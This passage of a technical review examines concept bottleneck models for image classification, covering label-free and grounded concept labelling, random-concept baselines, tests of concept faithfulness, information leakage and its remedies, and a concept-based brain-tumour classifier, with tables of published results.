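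Next, CLIP scores every training image against every concept, and these scores replace human labels. The method leaves the image network unchanged and trains a new linear layer on its features, with one unit per concept. Training makes each unit's activations rise and fall with CLIP's scores for its concept. To compare the activations with the scores, the method rescales both to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then cubes them so that the images with the strongest responses count most. After training, it deletes any unit that matches its concept poorly on new images.

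The last step fits a linear aggregator with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, leaving 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. A concept's contribution to an answer is its activation times its weight. For a photograph of a red-headed woodpecker, "a red head" contributed most, and the absence of "a rosy breast" also helped.

| Images | Original network | Original features, sparse aggregator | Label-free model |
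|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.80% | 82.96% | 86.40% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.10% | 58.34% | 65.13% |
| Birds | 76.70% | 75.96% | 74.31% |
| Places | 48.56% | 38.46% | 43.68% |
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 74.35% | 71.95% |

The label-free models lost between 2.4 and 5.0 percentage points of accuracy. They were the first concept bottleneck models applied to a dataset as large as ImageNet, and training them took hours, whereas labelling the concepts by hand would have taken months.

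Because the aggregator has few weights, Oikarinen and colleagues could also repair it by hand. When the ImageNet model mistook a grasshopper for a cricket, they adjusted the weights connecting the concept "a green color" to the two classes. Five such edits, which changed only ten weights in total, corrected 38 answers and made 17 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%.

### Labels that match the picture

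Park notes that label-free supervision is only as reliable as CLIP's scores, which may not reflect what an individual image shows. Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026) found in *CHOQOLATE* that CLIP's scores for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" rise and fall together, so the "tail" score rises even for pictures showing only a cat's face. In the 2024 study of concept alignment, a CLIP-based model classified 75.84% of birds correctly, but its concept accuracy was only 24.43%. On animals, the figures were 90.14% and 49.02%.

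*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) therefore requires each concept to be located in the image. A language model again proposes the concepts. Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text descriptions, then draws a box around each one it finds. The method discards low-confidence boxes and removes any concept left with no boxes at all. This excludes non-visual proposals such as "loud music", a concept in one of the label-free models. The remaining boxes determine which concepts are labelled present or absent in each image, and a linear layer learns from these labels with an ordinary concept loss. Some training images are crops of a single box, labelled only with that box's concept.

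Even with boxes, the labels still depend on the image's class, because the detector searches only for concepts proposed for that class. If a red head is visible but the language model didn't list it for that species, the label will be "absent".

Concepts can also come from a trained network. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) extracts candidate concepts from the network's activations and uses a multimodal model to name and score them. This favours concepts the network can already represent, but gives people less say in what the concepts are.

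### Replacing the concepts with random ones

High accuracy is weak evidence that any of these concept layers work as intended. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concept names with random strings and still got over 85% accuracy on 100 kinds of objects. In a more drastic control, Srivastava and colleagues gave each "concept" unit random weights and did not train it.

Such units can preserve everything the image network has computed. Suppose the network outputs just two features, *z*₁ and *z*₂, and a class depends on *z*₁ − *z*₂. Two random units compute *a* = *z*₁ + 2*z*₂ and *b* = 3*z*₁ − *z*₂, neither of which means anything. An aggregator can still recover *z*₁ − *z*₂ exactly by computing (3*b* − 2*a*)/7.

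Srivastava and colleagues proved a general version. Suppose the network has *d* features, a linear classifier gives them the weights *w*, and an aggregator tries to imitate this classifier using *k* random units. If *k* is less than *d*, the expected squared error is at most

*λ*(1 − *k*/*d*)‖*w*‖²,

where *λ* is the largest variance of the features in any direction and ‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squared weights. With half as many units as features, the bound is half of *λ*‖*w*‖², and once *k* reaches *d* the error is zero.

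In practice, fewer units may be enough. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) points out that activations tend to vary in far fewer than *d* independent ways. It also reports that, on CIFAR-100, post-hoc models with real concepts were only marginally more accurate than models with the same number of random units.

Srivastava and colleagues limit the number of effective concepts, the average number of non-zero weights per class, to make accuracy informative again. In the example with two features, an aggregator restricted to one unit can no longer recover *z*₁ − *z*₂. The table shows accuracy with five effective concepts.

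| Images and network | Random units | Label-free | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.55% | 84.05% | 88.55% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.52% | 56.52% | 65.73% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.04% | 52.88% | 59.74% |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.37% | 31.35% | 60.38% |
| Birds, network trained on birds | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% |

With CLIP as the image network, random units do much worse than VLG-CBM. In the last row, though, they reach 68.91% and beat the label-free model by 15 points. The image network in that row had already learned to separate these species, so perhaps even a few random mixtures of its features contain a lot of information about the species. An accuracy of 75.79% should therefore be compared with 68.91% rather than with the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 species.

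The limit has to apply during training, because showing a user only the five largest contributions doesn't stop the model from using many more. Deleting all but the five largest weights per class changed 49.21% of the label-free bird model's answers, compared with 0.12% for VLG-CBM.

With Tapli and colleagues' non-linear step inside the concept layer, described earlier, replacing relevant concepts with random strings lowered accuracy on the 100 kinds of objects by about 25 points, to about 60%. Guessing would give 1%. The choice of concepts therefore affects accuracy when the non-linear step is used, but accuracy is still not a good measure of how meaningful the concepts are.

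They also propose checking the list of concepts before training. An image-text model scores each image against all the concepts, and the check turns the 100 highest scores into probabilities and computes their entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*. The entropy is 0 if one concept has all the probability and 4.61 if all 100 are equal. On the 100 kinds of objects, the average entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for terms from Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. On birds, it was 4.31 for the human-chosen attributes and 4.49 for Roman law, so the check separates good lists from bad ones much less clearly when the concepts are fine details.

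### Testing the concepts directly

To measure the concepts themselves, Schmalwasser and colleagues needed images whose true concepts were known. They used computer-drawn objects in 36 classes, each with a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square. They trained a separate concept layer for each method, using features from a frozen network.

They then compared two aggregators. One was trained on the concept layer's outputs in the usual way. The other applied the correct rule for turning true concepts into a class, so it could succeed only if each output represented the concept it was named after.

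| How the concept layer learned | Concept accuracy | Learned aggregator | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels, 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Label-free, CLIP scores | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Label-free, DINOv3 scores | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| VLG-CBM, detected boxes | 85% | 100% | 4% |

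All six concept layers look excellent when judged only by the learned aggregator. With the correct rule, VLG-CBM's concepts did barely better than guessing, which gives 2.8%. Its concept accuracy is as high as 85% probably because most concepts are absent from any one image, and a detector that misses concepts is still right about the absent ones.

The second row shows that borrowed concepts can fail on new images. The layer had learned "striped" and the other concepts from images such as abstract patterns, where it was 98% accurate, but the same directions worked poorly on the drawn objects. Developers can estimate this risk without labelling any concepts in the new images. They train a classifier to predict from the network's activations which collection an image came from. If it does no better than chance, the activations for the two collections are similar and the concepts should transfer.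 Across the image sets in the study, this estimate had a correlation of over 0.9 with the actual errors.

The label-free models and VLG-CBM failed instead because their labels contain systematic errors. If a labeller marks "boat" whenever there is water, the errors correlate with the features for water, so the concept layer learns them. Random errors don't correlate with any particular feature and largely cancel out, so the layer trained with 25% random errors still reached 98%. Random flips did far more damage in the bird experiment by Park and colleagues described earlier, perhaps because a whole network can memorise wrong labels more easily than one linear layer on frozen features.

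Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest ranking automatic labellers by how strongly their errors correlate with the network's activations. Grounding DINO ranks best, with the lowest average correlation (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3). Yet VLG-CBM, which relies on Grounding DINO, did worst under the correct rule, so the size of the errors evidently matters too. The test was also unfair to Grounding DINO, because it used geometric shapes on a white background and Grounding DINO was trained on natural photographs. The results show that a model can get a perfect task score with useless concepts, but not how often this happens with photographs.

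### The accuracy gap on the same network

Published accuracies often depend more on the image network than on the concept method. Label-free models classify birds with 74.31% accuracy and post-hoc models with 58.8%, but they started from image networks with 76.7% and 61.2% accuracy respectively, so each lost about 2.4 points. Tapli and colleagues report 92.50% on CIFAR-100, compared with 65.13% for the label-free model, but they used a much stronger image network.

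A fairer comparison is with an ordinary linear classifier trained on the same frozen features. Tapli and colleagues made this comparison for four image networks on 100 kinds of objects from ImageNet, and combined each network with four image-text models that supplied the concept scores.

| Image network | Linear classifier | Best concept model | Worst concept model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.30% | 90.12% | 85.56% |
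| DINOv2 | 92.72% | 92.22% | 89.28% |
| Franca | 94.10% | 93.68% | 88.40% |
| Perception Encoder | 96.56% | 96.14% | 93.56% |

In these 2026 results, the gap is between 0.4 and 1.2 points with a well-chosen image-text model. It is much larger on the 365 kinds of places, where a ResNet-50 reached 47.33% with a linear classifier and 35.44% with concepts. Both sets of concept models were trained to imitate the linear classifier's scores. Without imitation, the concept model's accuracy on places was 33.64%. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that imitation might also bring in information that the named concepts don't contain.

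### When the concepts leave something out

Some of the gap may come from an incomplete list of concepts. Suppose 100 photographs have the same true concepts, but 60 show one species and 40 show another. A model that predicts the species from the concepts alone can classify at most 60 photographs correctly, however well it detects the concepts. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, call a set of concepts incomplete if uncertainty about the answer remains once all the concepts are known.

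Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that concept lists are normally incomplete, because nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. Using language models to write the lists doesn't solve this, since networks built on those lists still perform worse than ordinary ones. Some distinctions are also hard to put into words. Oikarinen and colleagues found that their ImageNet model confused snake species with fine patterns that no concept on its list described.

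In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) measured the damage from missing concepts by keeping only 22 of the 112 bird attributes and 9 of the 85 animal attributes.

| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Named concepts only | 71.3% | 49.0% | 91.9% | 68.4% |
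| Concept embeddings | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Concepts plus residual outputs | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |
| Linear classifier given true concepts | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |

With the full lists, using concepts barely reduced accuracy, and on birds it improved it. These lists are complete by construction, because all members of a class share the same labels and no two classes have identical ones. With the short lists, the model restricted to named concepts lost over 20 points on both tasks. On birds, its accuracy fell far below the 84.9% possible with the true values of the 22 concepts. Presumably a long list, unlike a short one, contains overlapping clues that make up for a few wrong predictions.

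The models in the third and fourth rows recover the loss by letting other information through. A concept embedding model represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of one, so the list can hold information beyond the concept. Marcou and colleagues add 20 unnamed "residual" outputs next to the concepts. On animals, both kinds of model beat the classifier that had the true values of all nine concepts, so they must be using information the nine concepts don't contain. In a simpler version from 2022, Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained a second predictor on the original features and added its scores to those from the concepts, which raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 52.0% to 68.0%.

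Like the side channel in the multi-task models described earlier, residual outputs can make corrections useless. Marcou and colleagues therefore let corrections spread. Their model learns how the concept scores and residual outputs vary together, and a correction shifts each residual output by

(covariance ÷ variance of the concept score) × (corrected score − predicted score).

If a concept has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with a residual output, correcting the concept from 0 to 2 raises the residual output by 1. Training also penalises answers that are still wrong after every concept is set to its true value. In bird classification with 22 concepts, correcting all of them raised accuracy to over 90%. When the team used 500 residual outputs and left out the penalty, corrections had almost no effect.

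Users will rarely correct every concept, though, and a partial correction can make the answer worse. Verghese and colleagues found more of this harm when the concepts were incomplete, and the penalty on fully corrected inputs didn't reliably prevent it. They added a second penalty that applies whenever one more correction increases the task loss. Using both penalties made harmful corrections substantially rarer and less damaging, while concept and task accuracy stayed about the same.

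## Does a module carry only the concept it is named after?

Suppose two species of bird both have black wings, and a "black wing" module outputs 0.6 for one species and 0.9 for the other. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the module is right every time. But an aggregator that applies a threshold of 0.75 to the same output can separate the two species. This extra information about species, beyond wing colour, is called leakage. An explanation that gives "black wing" as the reason for choosing one species over the other is wrong, because both have black wings.

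The concept loss does little to prevent this. When a concept is present, the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the module's output. If the module outputs 0.99 for both species, the average loss is 0.01. If it outputs 0.9 for one and 0.99 for the other, the average is 0.06. An aggregator that has to guess between the species has a task loss of −log 0.5, or 0.69. Under joint training, a small increase in concept loss can therefore remove a much larger task loss.

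The extra information can also lie in how the modules' outputs compare. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of cats and dogs, which both have fur and a tail. If a network gives "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" for cats, and the reverse for dogs, the aggregator can identify the animal by checking which probability is higher.

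Espinosa Zarlenga defines leakage using mutual information. *I*(*A*; *B*) is the amount by which knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *B*. Let *C*ᵢ be the true value of a concept, *Ĉ*ᵢ the module's output and *Y* the answer. There is task leakage if

*I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *Y*) > *I*(*C*ᵢ; *Y*),

and inter-concept leakage if *I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *C*ⱼ) > *I*(*C*ᵢ; *C*ⱼ) for some other concept *C*ⱼ. If the two black-winged species are equally common, the true concept provides no information about which one is in the picture, while the module's output provides one bit, enough to settle the question.

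Measures proposed in 2025 can only estimate these quantities from a trained model's outputs, because the outputs are continuous and often consist of many numbers. The comparison can also miss some leakage. If a "black wing" module responded to beak colour instead, and beak colour were as informative about the species as wing colour, the two sides of the first inequality would be equal. A safer measure is how much information the output adds once the true concept is known.

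### One concept at a time

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by reducing the knee x-ray model to a single concept unit. One sign of arthritis, such as a bone spur, only partly predicts the severity grade. If a model with one unit predicts the grade better than is possible from the sign's true value, the unit must carry other information. They repeated the test for each of the ten signs. The table gives the root mean square error in the grade.

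| Model | One concept, range | One concept, average | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.69 | 0.16 |

With joint training, one unit predicted the grade almost as well as ten, whichever sign it was named after. Its error was far below the lowest possible using only the true value of that sign, so most of the information about the grade that it passed to the aggregator was not about that sign.

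Margeloiu and colleagues also compared how much each concept mattered to different models' predictions of bird species. The importances in the sequentially trained model explained 47% of the variation in those of a model that used true concepts, compared with 24% for the jointly trained model. The most important concepts in a jointly trained model may therefore be a poor guide to which attributes distinguish the species.

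They concluded that sequential and independent training performed about as well as the true concepts, and that neither method trained the units to predict the grade. However, the sequentially trained model had a lower error than the true concept for nine of the ten signs and tied on the tenth. The differences are small, but they suggest that some information leaks even when the task loss never reaches the concept units.

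### Leakage without the task loss

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, confirmed this with a test whose concepts were useless by design. The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and the two concepts were "is 4" and "is 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the images, so the correct value of both concepts was always "absent". With sequential training, the aggregator should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

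This happens because a module's probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent". A 9 probably looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the "is 4" output will be higher for the 9, even if both outputs are close to zero. The "is 4" outputs had a correlation of −0.72 with the images' positions along the direction in which the images varied most. That position alone distinguished odd from even digits 86% of the time.

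The concepts don't even need to mean anything. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues defined each concept by a random flat boundary through the space of pixel values, and labelled each image by the side it fell on. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, this time among only 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from zeros and ones | Accuracy from probabilities |
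|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network trained directly on the pixels reached 99%, so the probabilities for 100 random concepts preserved most of what the task required. The zeros and ones also became more informative as their number grew, which is a reason to keep concept lists short. This isn't leakage under the definition above, because the zeros and ones were the correct values of the concepts.

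The amount of leakage depends on technical choices as well as on the concepts. On a synthetic dataset, the true concepts predicted the answer with 74.5% accuracy. The outputs of a concept network trained without the task loss gave 95.9%, or 89.5% when the network mapped them to the range from 0 to 1. So if a predicted probability of "increased tremors" predicts Parkinson's disease well, that does not show that tremors themselves do.

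These results are directly relevant to networks trained separately for each concept, such as the road-sign modules of Heidemann and colleagues. Separate training does not reward a module for encoding the answer, but its outputs can still reflect other aspects of how an image looks. Whether this extra information affects the answer depends on the aggregator. A decision tree trained on the outputs can learn to separate two species by a threshold of 0.75, but a nearest-centroid aggregator cannot, because it compares the outputs with a fixed table. Independent training also prevents the aggregator from learning to use the extra information, but the information remains in the outputs, and another aggregator trained on them later could use it.

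### Missing concepts make it worse

Leakage helps a network more when the concept list omits something the answer depends on. Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers for each example and asked whether at least two were positive, but their concept list included only the signs of the first two. Those signs settle the answer when they agree, but half the time they differ and the answer depends on the third. The best possible accuracy from these two signs alone is therefore 75%.

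A jointly trained model with just two concept units exceeded 90%. Each unit predicted its own sign almost perfectly but also contained information about the missing sign. The team measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each unit had an AUC of about 0.75 for the missing sign. Even when all three signs were on the list, the units had AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67 for each other's signs, although the signs were unrelated in the data.

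Adding a spare, unnamed unit to the model did not solve the problem. The spare unit did not reliably learn the missing sign, and the named units still carried information about it.

Concept whitening, which makes a layer's units uncorrelated, leaked too. In a task based on the digits 1 to 6, all three concepts could be predicted from any of the axes examined. One reason is that uncorrelated numbers can still depend on each other. If *a* is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, then *a* and *a*² are uncorrelated, even though *a* determines *a*². Another reason is that each axis holds a map of values across the image, and the method checks only a single summary of that map.

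### Binary outputs and dependent concepts

The most obvious remedy is to round each module's output to 0 or 1. Both 0.6 and 0.9 become 1, so the aggregator receives the same value for the two black-winged species. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on two datasets whose concepts contained no information about the answer. Models that passed on probabilities were highly accurate, which only leakage can explain. Rounding the outputs reduced accuracy to about 50%, the level expected without leakage.

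Havasi and colleagues keep the uncertainty in the module's output but stop the aggregator from using it as a code for other information. They train the aggregator on true concept values. For a new image, they draw several lists of zeros and ones according to the modules' probabilities, compute an answer for each list, and average the answers. If the module's output for "black wing" is 0.6, about 60% of the lists have a one for that concept. The aggregator gives the two black-winged species equal probability on each of those lists, so they tie in the average, as they also do when the output is 0.9.

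Binary models usually lose accuracy, and one of the two reasons Havasi and colleagues give is that the concept list is incomplete. They suggest measuring this with a completeness score, which divides the information the concepts give about the answer by the information the concepts and the image give together. If the concepts provide 3 bits and the image raises the total to 4, the score is 0.75. For incomplete lists, they add a side channel.

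The other reason is that the modules don't account for how concepts depend on each other, which was also a limitation of the networks reading two bits. If a blurred animal has either fur or scales, sampling the two concepts separately will often produce both or neither. Their autoregressive model predicts the concepts in sequence, using the image and the values already sampled. If it samples "fur", it gives "scales" a probability near zero, so impossible combinations become rare.

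In bird classification, modelling the dependence between concepts can more than make up for the accuracy lost by using binary outputs. In the experiments by Galliamov and colleagues described earlier, the autoregressive model reached 76.1% accuracy, higher than the jointly trained models with either binary outputs or probabilities. But it had the full list of bird attributes, and modelling dependence cannot supply information that is missing from all the concepts.

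### Sufficient but not minimal

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. The concept loss rewards a unit for being sufficient, which means that its output contains all the information needed to recover the concept. Nothing rewards the unit for being minimal, which means that its output contains no other information about the image. The "black wing" outputs of 0.6 and 0.9 are sufficient but not minimal. A unit could even encode the whole image and still have a perfect concept loss.

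The minimal concept bottleneck model adds a third term to the task loss and the concept loss to minimise *I*(*Z*ⱼ; *X* | *C*ⱼ), the information that unit *Z*ⱼ contains about the image *X* when the true concept *C*ⱼ is already known. This information is zero if all images with the same concept value produce the same distribution of outputs.

This quantity is hard to compute, so they replace it with a prediction problem. A second small function tries to predict the unit's output from the true concept alone, and the penalty is the average divergence

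*D*_KL( *p*(*z*ⱼ | *x*) ‖ *q*(*z*ⱼ | *c*ⱼ) ),

which measures how far the output distribution for this image is from the one predicted for its concept value. Both are bell curves with a variance of 1, so the divergence is simply half the squared distance between their centres. For a yes/no concept, the predicted centre is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent.

Suppose the unit's values are logits, as in the bird models described earlier. The probabilities 0.6 and 0.9 then correspond to 0.41 and 2.20. Both species have black wings, so the target for both is 3. The penalties are (3 − 0.41)²/2, or about 3.4, and (3 − 2.20)²/2, or about 0.3. Training moves both values towards 3, and as they get closer, the random noise in the output hides the remaining difference. The targets also simplify interventions. To indicate that the wing is black, a user sets the unit to 3 instead of the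 95th percentile of its past values.

To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some known properties off the concept list and tested whether the units revealed them. Their score is the share of the initial uncertainty about an omitted property that the unit values remove once the true concepts are known. If the uncertainty is 2 bits at first, 1.5 bits once the concepts are known, and 1 bit once the unit values are known too, the score is 0.5/2, or 25%.

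In MPI3D, a set of object pictures, the task was to name an object's shape, and the hidden property that mattered for the task was the object's horizontal position. On CIFAR-10 and the bird photographs, the hidden properties were the attributes left off the list. The table gives leakage and task accuracy as percentages.

| Model | MPI3D: leakage | MPI3D: accuracy | CIFAR-10: leakage | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Birds: leakage | Birds: accuracy |
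|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 35.0 | 100.0 | 19.8 | 72.1 | 3.8 | 77.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 28.1 | 99.9 | 18.5 | 73.8 | 3.8 | 77.6 |
| Concept embeddings | 43.2 | 100.0 | 27.2 | 73.1 | 3.9 | 77.5 |
| Autoregressive, binary | 28.2 | 24.2 | 18.2 | 68.9 | 3.9 | 75.5 |
| Minimal, weak penalty | 10.7 | 92.7 | 18.0 | 72.4 | 3.4 | 78.3 |
| Minimal, strong penalty | 0.0 | 24.9 | 17.6 | 70.5 | 2.4 | 73.5 |

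On MPI3D, the ordinary concept bottleneck model is right 99.9% of the time, but models that use only the concepts are right about 24% of the time. Task accuracy is misleading here because nearly all of the ordinary model's apparent success came from information the concepts don't contain.

The autoregressive model has the same low accuracy as the strongly penalised one, but as much leakage as the ordinary model, because it converts the values to zeros and ones after the layer in which Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage. Its aggregator cannot use the extra information, but anyone who interprets the layer itself still finds it there.

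Ordinary models also kept information irrelevant to the task. On Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn scenes, their units removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation. With the penalty, at any strength, this fell to zero.

The penalty was much less effective on photographs. On CIFAR-10, it cut leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6% and lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all the extra information remains difficult for varied images. The penalty hardly reduced concept accuracy, which on birds was 96.3% for the ordinary model and 95.8% with the strongest penalty.

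The penalty also made corrections more useful. Correcting several concepts sometimes increased an ordinary model's error, because overwriting a unit also erased leaked information that its aggregator used. Weak and medium penalties gave the best results when users corrected some but not all of the concepts. On animal photographs, where there was little leakage to begin with, corrections helped all the methods about equally.

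In practice, developers can't calculate this leakage score because they have no labels for the concepts they forgot. Almudévar and colleagues suggest using the oracle impurity score instead to choose the penalty's strength. Developers can calculate it from the labels they already have, because it compares how strongly the units are related to each other with how strongly the true concepts are. Across models, its rank correlation with the leakage score was between 0.66 and 0.90, depending on the dataset.

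### Limiting the total information

Galliamov and colleagues penalise *I*(*X*; *C*), the total information that the concept outputs contain about the image. This penalty is less selective than that of Almudévar and colleagues because it also counts information about the concepts themselves, so the task and concept losses have to preserve what the model needs. However, developers can add it to many kinds of concept model without changing their design.

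The next table shows the effect of one version of the penalty on birds. A lower impurity score means less leakage between concepts.

| Model | Impurity score | With penalty | Task accuracy | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, joint training | 4.69 | 2.01 | 70.8% | 72.7% |
| Binary, joint training | 4.31 | 2.59 | 65.0% | 65.4% |
| Binary, independent training | 3.77 | 3.58 | 64.4% | 68.9% |
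| Autoregressive | 3.90 | 2.84 | 76.1% | 77.7% |

Without the penalty, the binary models scored only a little better than the one that used probabilities, and independent training did not bring the score close to zero. The penalty reduced leakage in the jointly trained models and slightly improved their accuracy. For the independently trained model, the reduction was well within the variation between runs. On animals, several of the binary models became slightly less accurate with the penalty.

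Removing concepts affected the impurity score more than the penalty did. When the team removed the half of the concepts most useful for predicting the species, the score of the jointly trained model with probabilities rose from 4.69 to 16.29. With the same concepts missing, the penalty reduced the score to 13.26, still nearly three times that of the unpenalised model with the full list.

It is also unclear why the penalty works. Galliamov and colleagues estimated the information in the models' outputs during training and found that the outputs of ordinary concept bottleneck models sometimes contained less information about the image than those of penalised models. They suggest that ordinary models discard useful features along with useless ones. They may be right, but their finding means that the lower leakage didn't always come from reducing the quantity that the method penalises.

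### Can leakage be benign?

Espinosa Zarlenga objects to treating all leakage as a defect, because concept lists are normally incomplete. In experiments with fewer and fewer bird attributes, models that limit task leakage, such as independently trained ones, lost the most accuracy. If the list omits something important, the named concepts cannot fully explain the right answer, whether or not the model leaks.

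Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it lets a model stay accurate without making corrections less useful. Training the model to also answer correctly when every concept is set to its true value encourages this kind of leakage. Verghese and colleagues found that this training did not reliably prevent harm from correcting only some of the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage could make corrections fail on unfamiliar kinds of images, and that a model might leak misleading cues, although misleading cues are a danger for neural networks in general.

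This defence works best if the concepts are meant to let people correct the model, and is weaker if people read the outputs as evidence. A doctor who sees "bone spur: 0.6" will take it as uncertainty about a bone spur, and may order another scan to settle it. If the number is 0.6 because of something else in the x-ray, the scan won't help, even if the model responds well to corrections.

### Reading a concept from the wrong part of the picture

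A module can also be misleading without leakage as defined above. If it detects a cue that always accompanies its concept, as with the octagon and the word "STOP", its output contains nothing beyond the label, so measures of leakage will not detect the problem.

Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output, to look for errors of this kind. Their main method, integrated gradients, gradually changes a blank or noisy image into the real one and adds up each pixel's effect along the way. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and none of the three methods they tried highlighted the leg for "leg color". This happened with both joint and independent training, so the task loss was not the only cause.

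This is probably because every photograph of a species had the same attribute labels, so a unit that recognised the species from the whole bird could get "leg color" right without using the legs. However, Margeloiu and colleagues warn that existing saliency methods may not suit concept models. A more direct test is to alter or cover the leg and see whether the output changes. Developers can prevent the problem by giving each module only its own part of the picture, as Ngo and colleagues did.

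The aggregator can also exploit accidental correlations, even if every concept score is reasonable. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) describes models that take concept scores from CLIP. Such a model may recognise cats partly by their scores for "body paint" or "doors", concepts meant for vehicles. The aggregator can use these scores because they happen to differ between cats and other classes, regardless of what the concepts are called.

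To reduce this, Wang and Paschke arrange the classes in a tree and give each branching point its own short list of concepts. One branching point might separate animals from vehicles, and a later one cats from dogs. The probability of "cat" is essentially the product of the probabilities along its path, so 0.9 for "animal" and 0.8 for "cat" give 0.72. The decision between cats and dogs cannot use "doors", because that concept isn't on its list. They report about the same accuracy as ordinary models with the same number of concepts. The restriction makes irrelevant concepts harder to use, but it doesn't ensure that the scores for the remaining concepts are right.

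An unlisted concept can also distort the relationship between listed ones. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and knows two concepts, the distance to the North Pole and the distance to the South Pole. On the Earth's surface, getting closer to one pole means getting further from the other. But a traveller who goes deep underground gets closer to both, which makes no sense to someone without the concept of depth.

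One way to detect a missing concept is to compare the signs of relationships inside a network. The two distances have a negative relationship with each other, and each also has a negative relationship with depth. The product of the two relationships with depth is positive, which conflicts with the negative relationship between the distances. In 50 simulations, the measure of conflict was significantly higher for a round Earth than for a flat one, but only when the comparison gave more weight to directions that affected the answer. Even when this method detects a missing concept, developers still have to work out what it is.

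### One concept in several modules

Some designs have several modules for the same concept, and the name may be accurate for one but not another. In *ConceptM3oE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built such a network to classify brain tumours in children. Their main dataset has 199 microscope slides from 196 patients, in four tumour classes. The network receives patches of the slide image and a graph of how the cells are arranged.

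Four experts process these inputs. One is meant to rely on the image, one on the cell graph, one on evidence that both inputs contain, and one on evidence that appears only when the inputs are combined. During training, the team adds random noise to one input at a time. Training penalises the image expert if its prediction stays the same when the image is noisy, or if it changes when the graph is noisy. The shared-evidence expert's prediction should not change in either case, and the combined-evidence expert's prediction should change in both.

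Every expert has its own output for each of ten concepts. Five describe the tissue, such as how densely packed the cells are (cellularity) and how many are dividing (mitotic activity). The other five are laboratory markers, such as the protein GFAP. A gate sets each expert's weight for each slide.

Wang and colleagues measured how well each of the four experts detected each concept. For cellularity, mitotic activity and the marker ALK1, the experts for shared and combined evidence had AUCs between 0.76 and 0.86, but the image and graph experts were near or below chance, even though their outputs were labelled with the same concepts. For GFAP, all four experts had AUCs of at least 0.81.

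The gate gave the graph expert the largest overall weight, including 0.56 for high-grade tumours, although that expert learned relatively few concepts well. Wang and colleagues explain that classifying tumours and detecting concepts are separate goals, and that the graph expert contributes mainly to classification.

This affects the explanations. Among the tissue concepts, the graph expert's "mitotic activity" output contributed most to the non-glial tumour class, one of the four classes. That expert was no better than chance at detecting mitotic activity, so its output probably carried some other information. The contribution was small, and the laboratory markers mattered more for this class. But an explanation that added up the four experts' outputs under one name would hide the problem.

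Each expert also passes on more than its concept outputs. The network turns each concept into a list of 16 numbers, and a residual path adds further information from the expert. When the team replaced these lists with the single concept values that a doctor would read, the average F1 score across the tumour classes fell from 0.749 to 0.415 in a version that used only the laboratory markers, and from 0.747 to 0.368 in the version with both levels of concepts.

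In one example, the network correctly classified a high-grade tumour, and five of its six most influential concepts matched an independent pathologist's reasoning. The sixth was mitotic activity. The pathology report recorded six dividing cells in ten microscope fields, but the network gave "high mitotic activity" a probability of 0.019.

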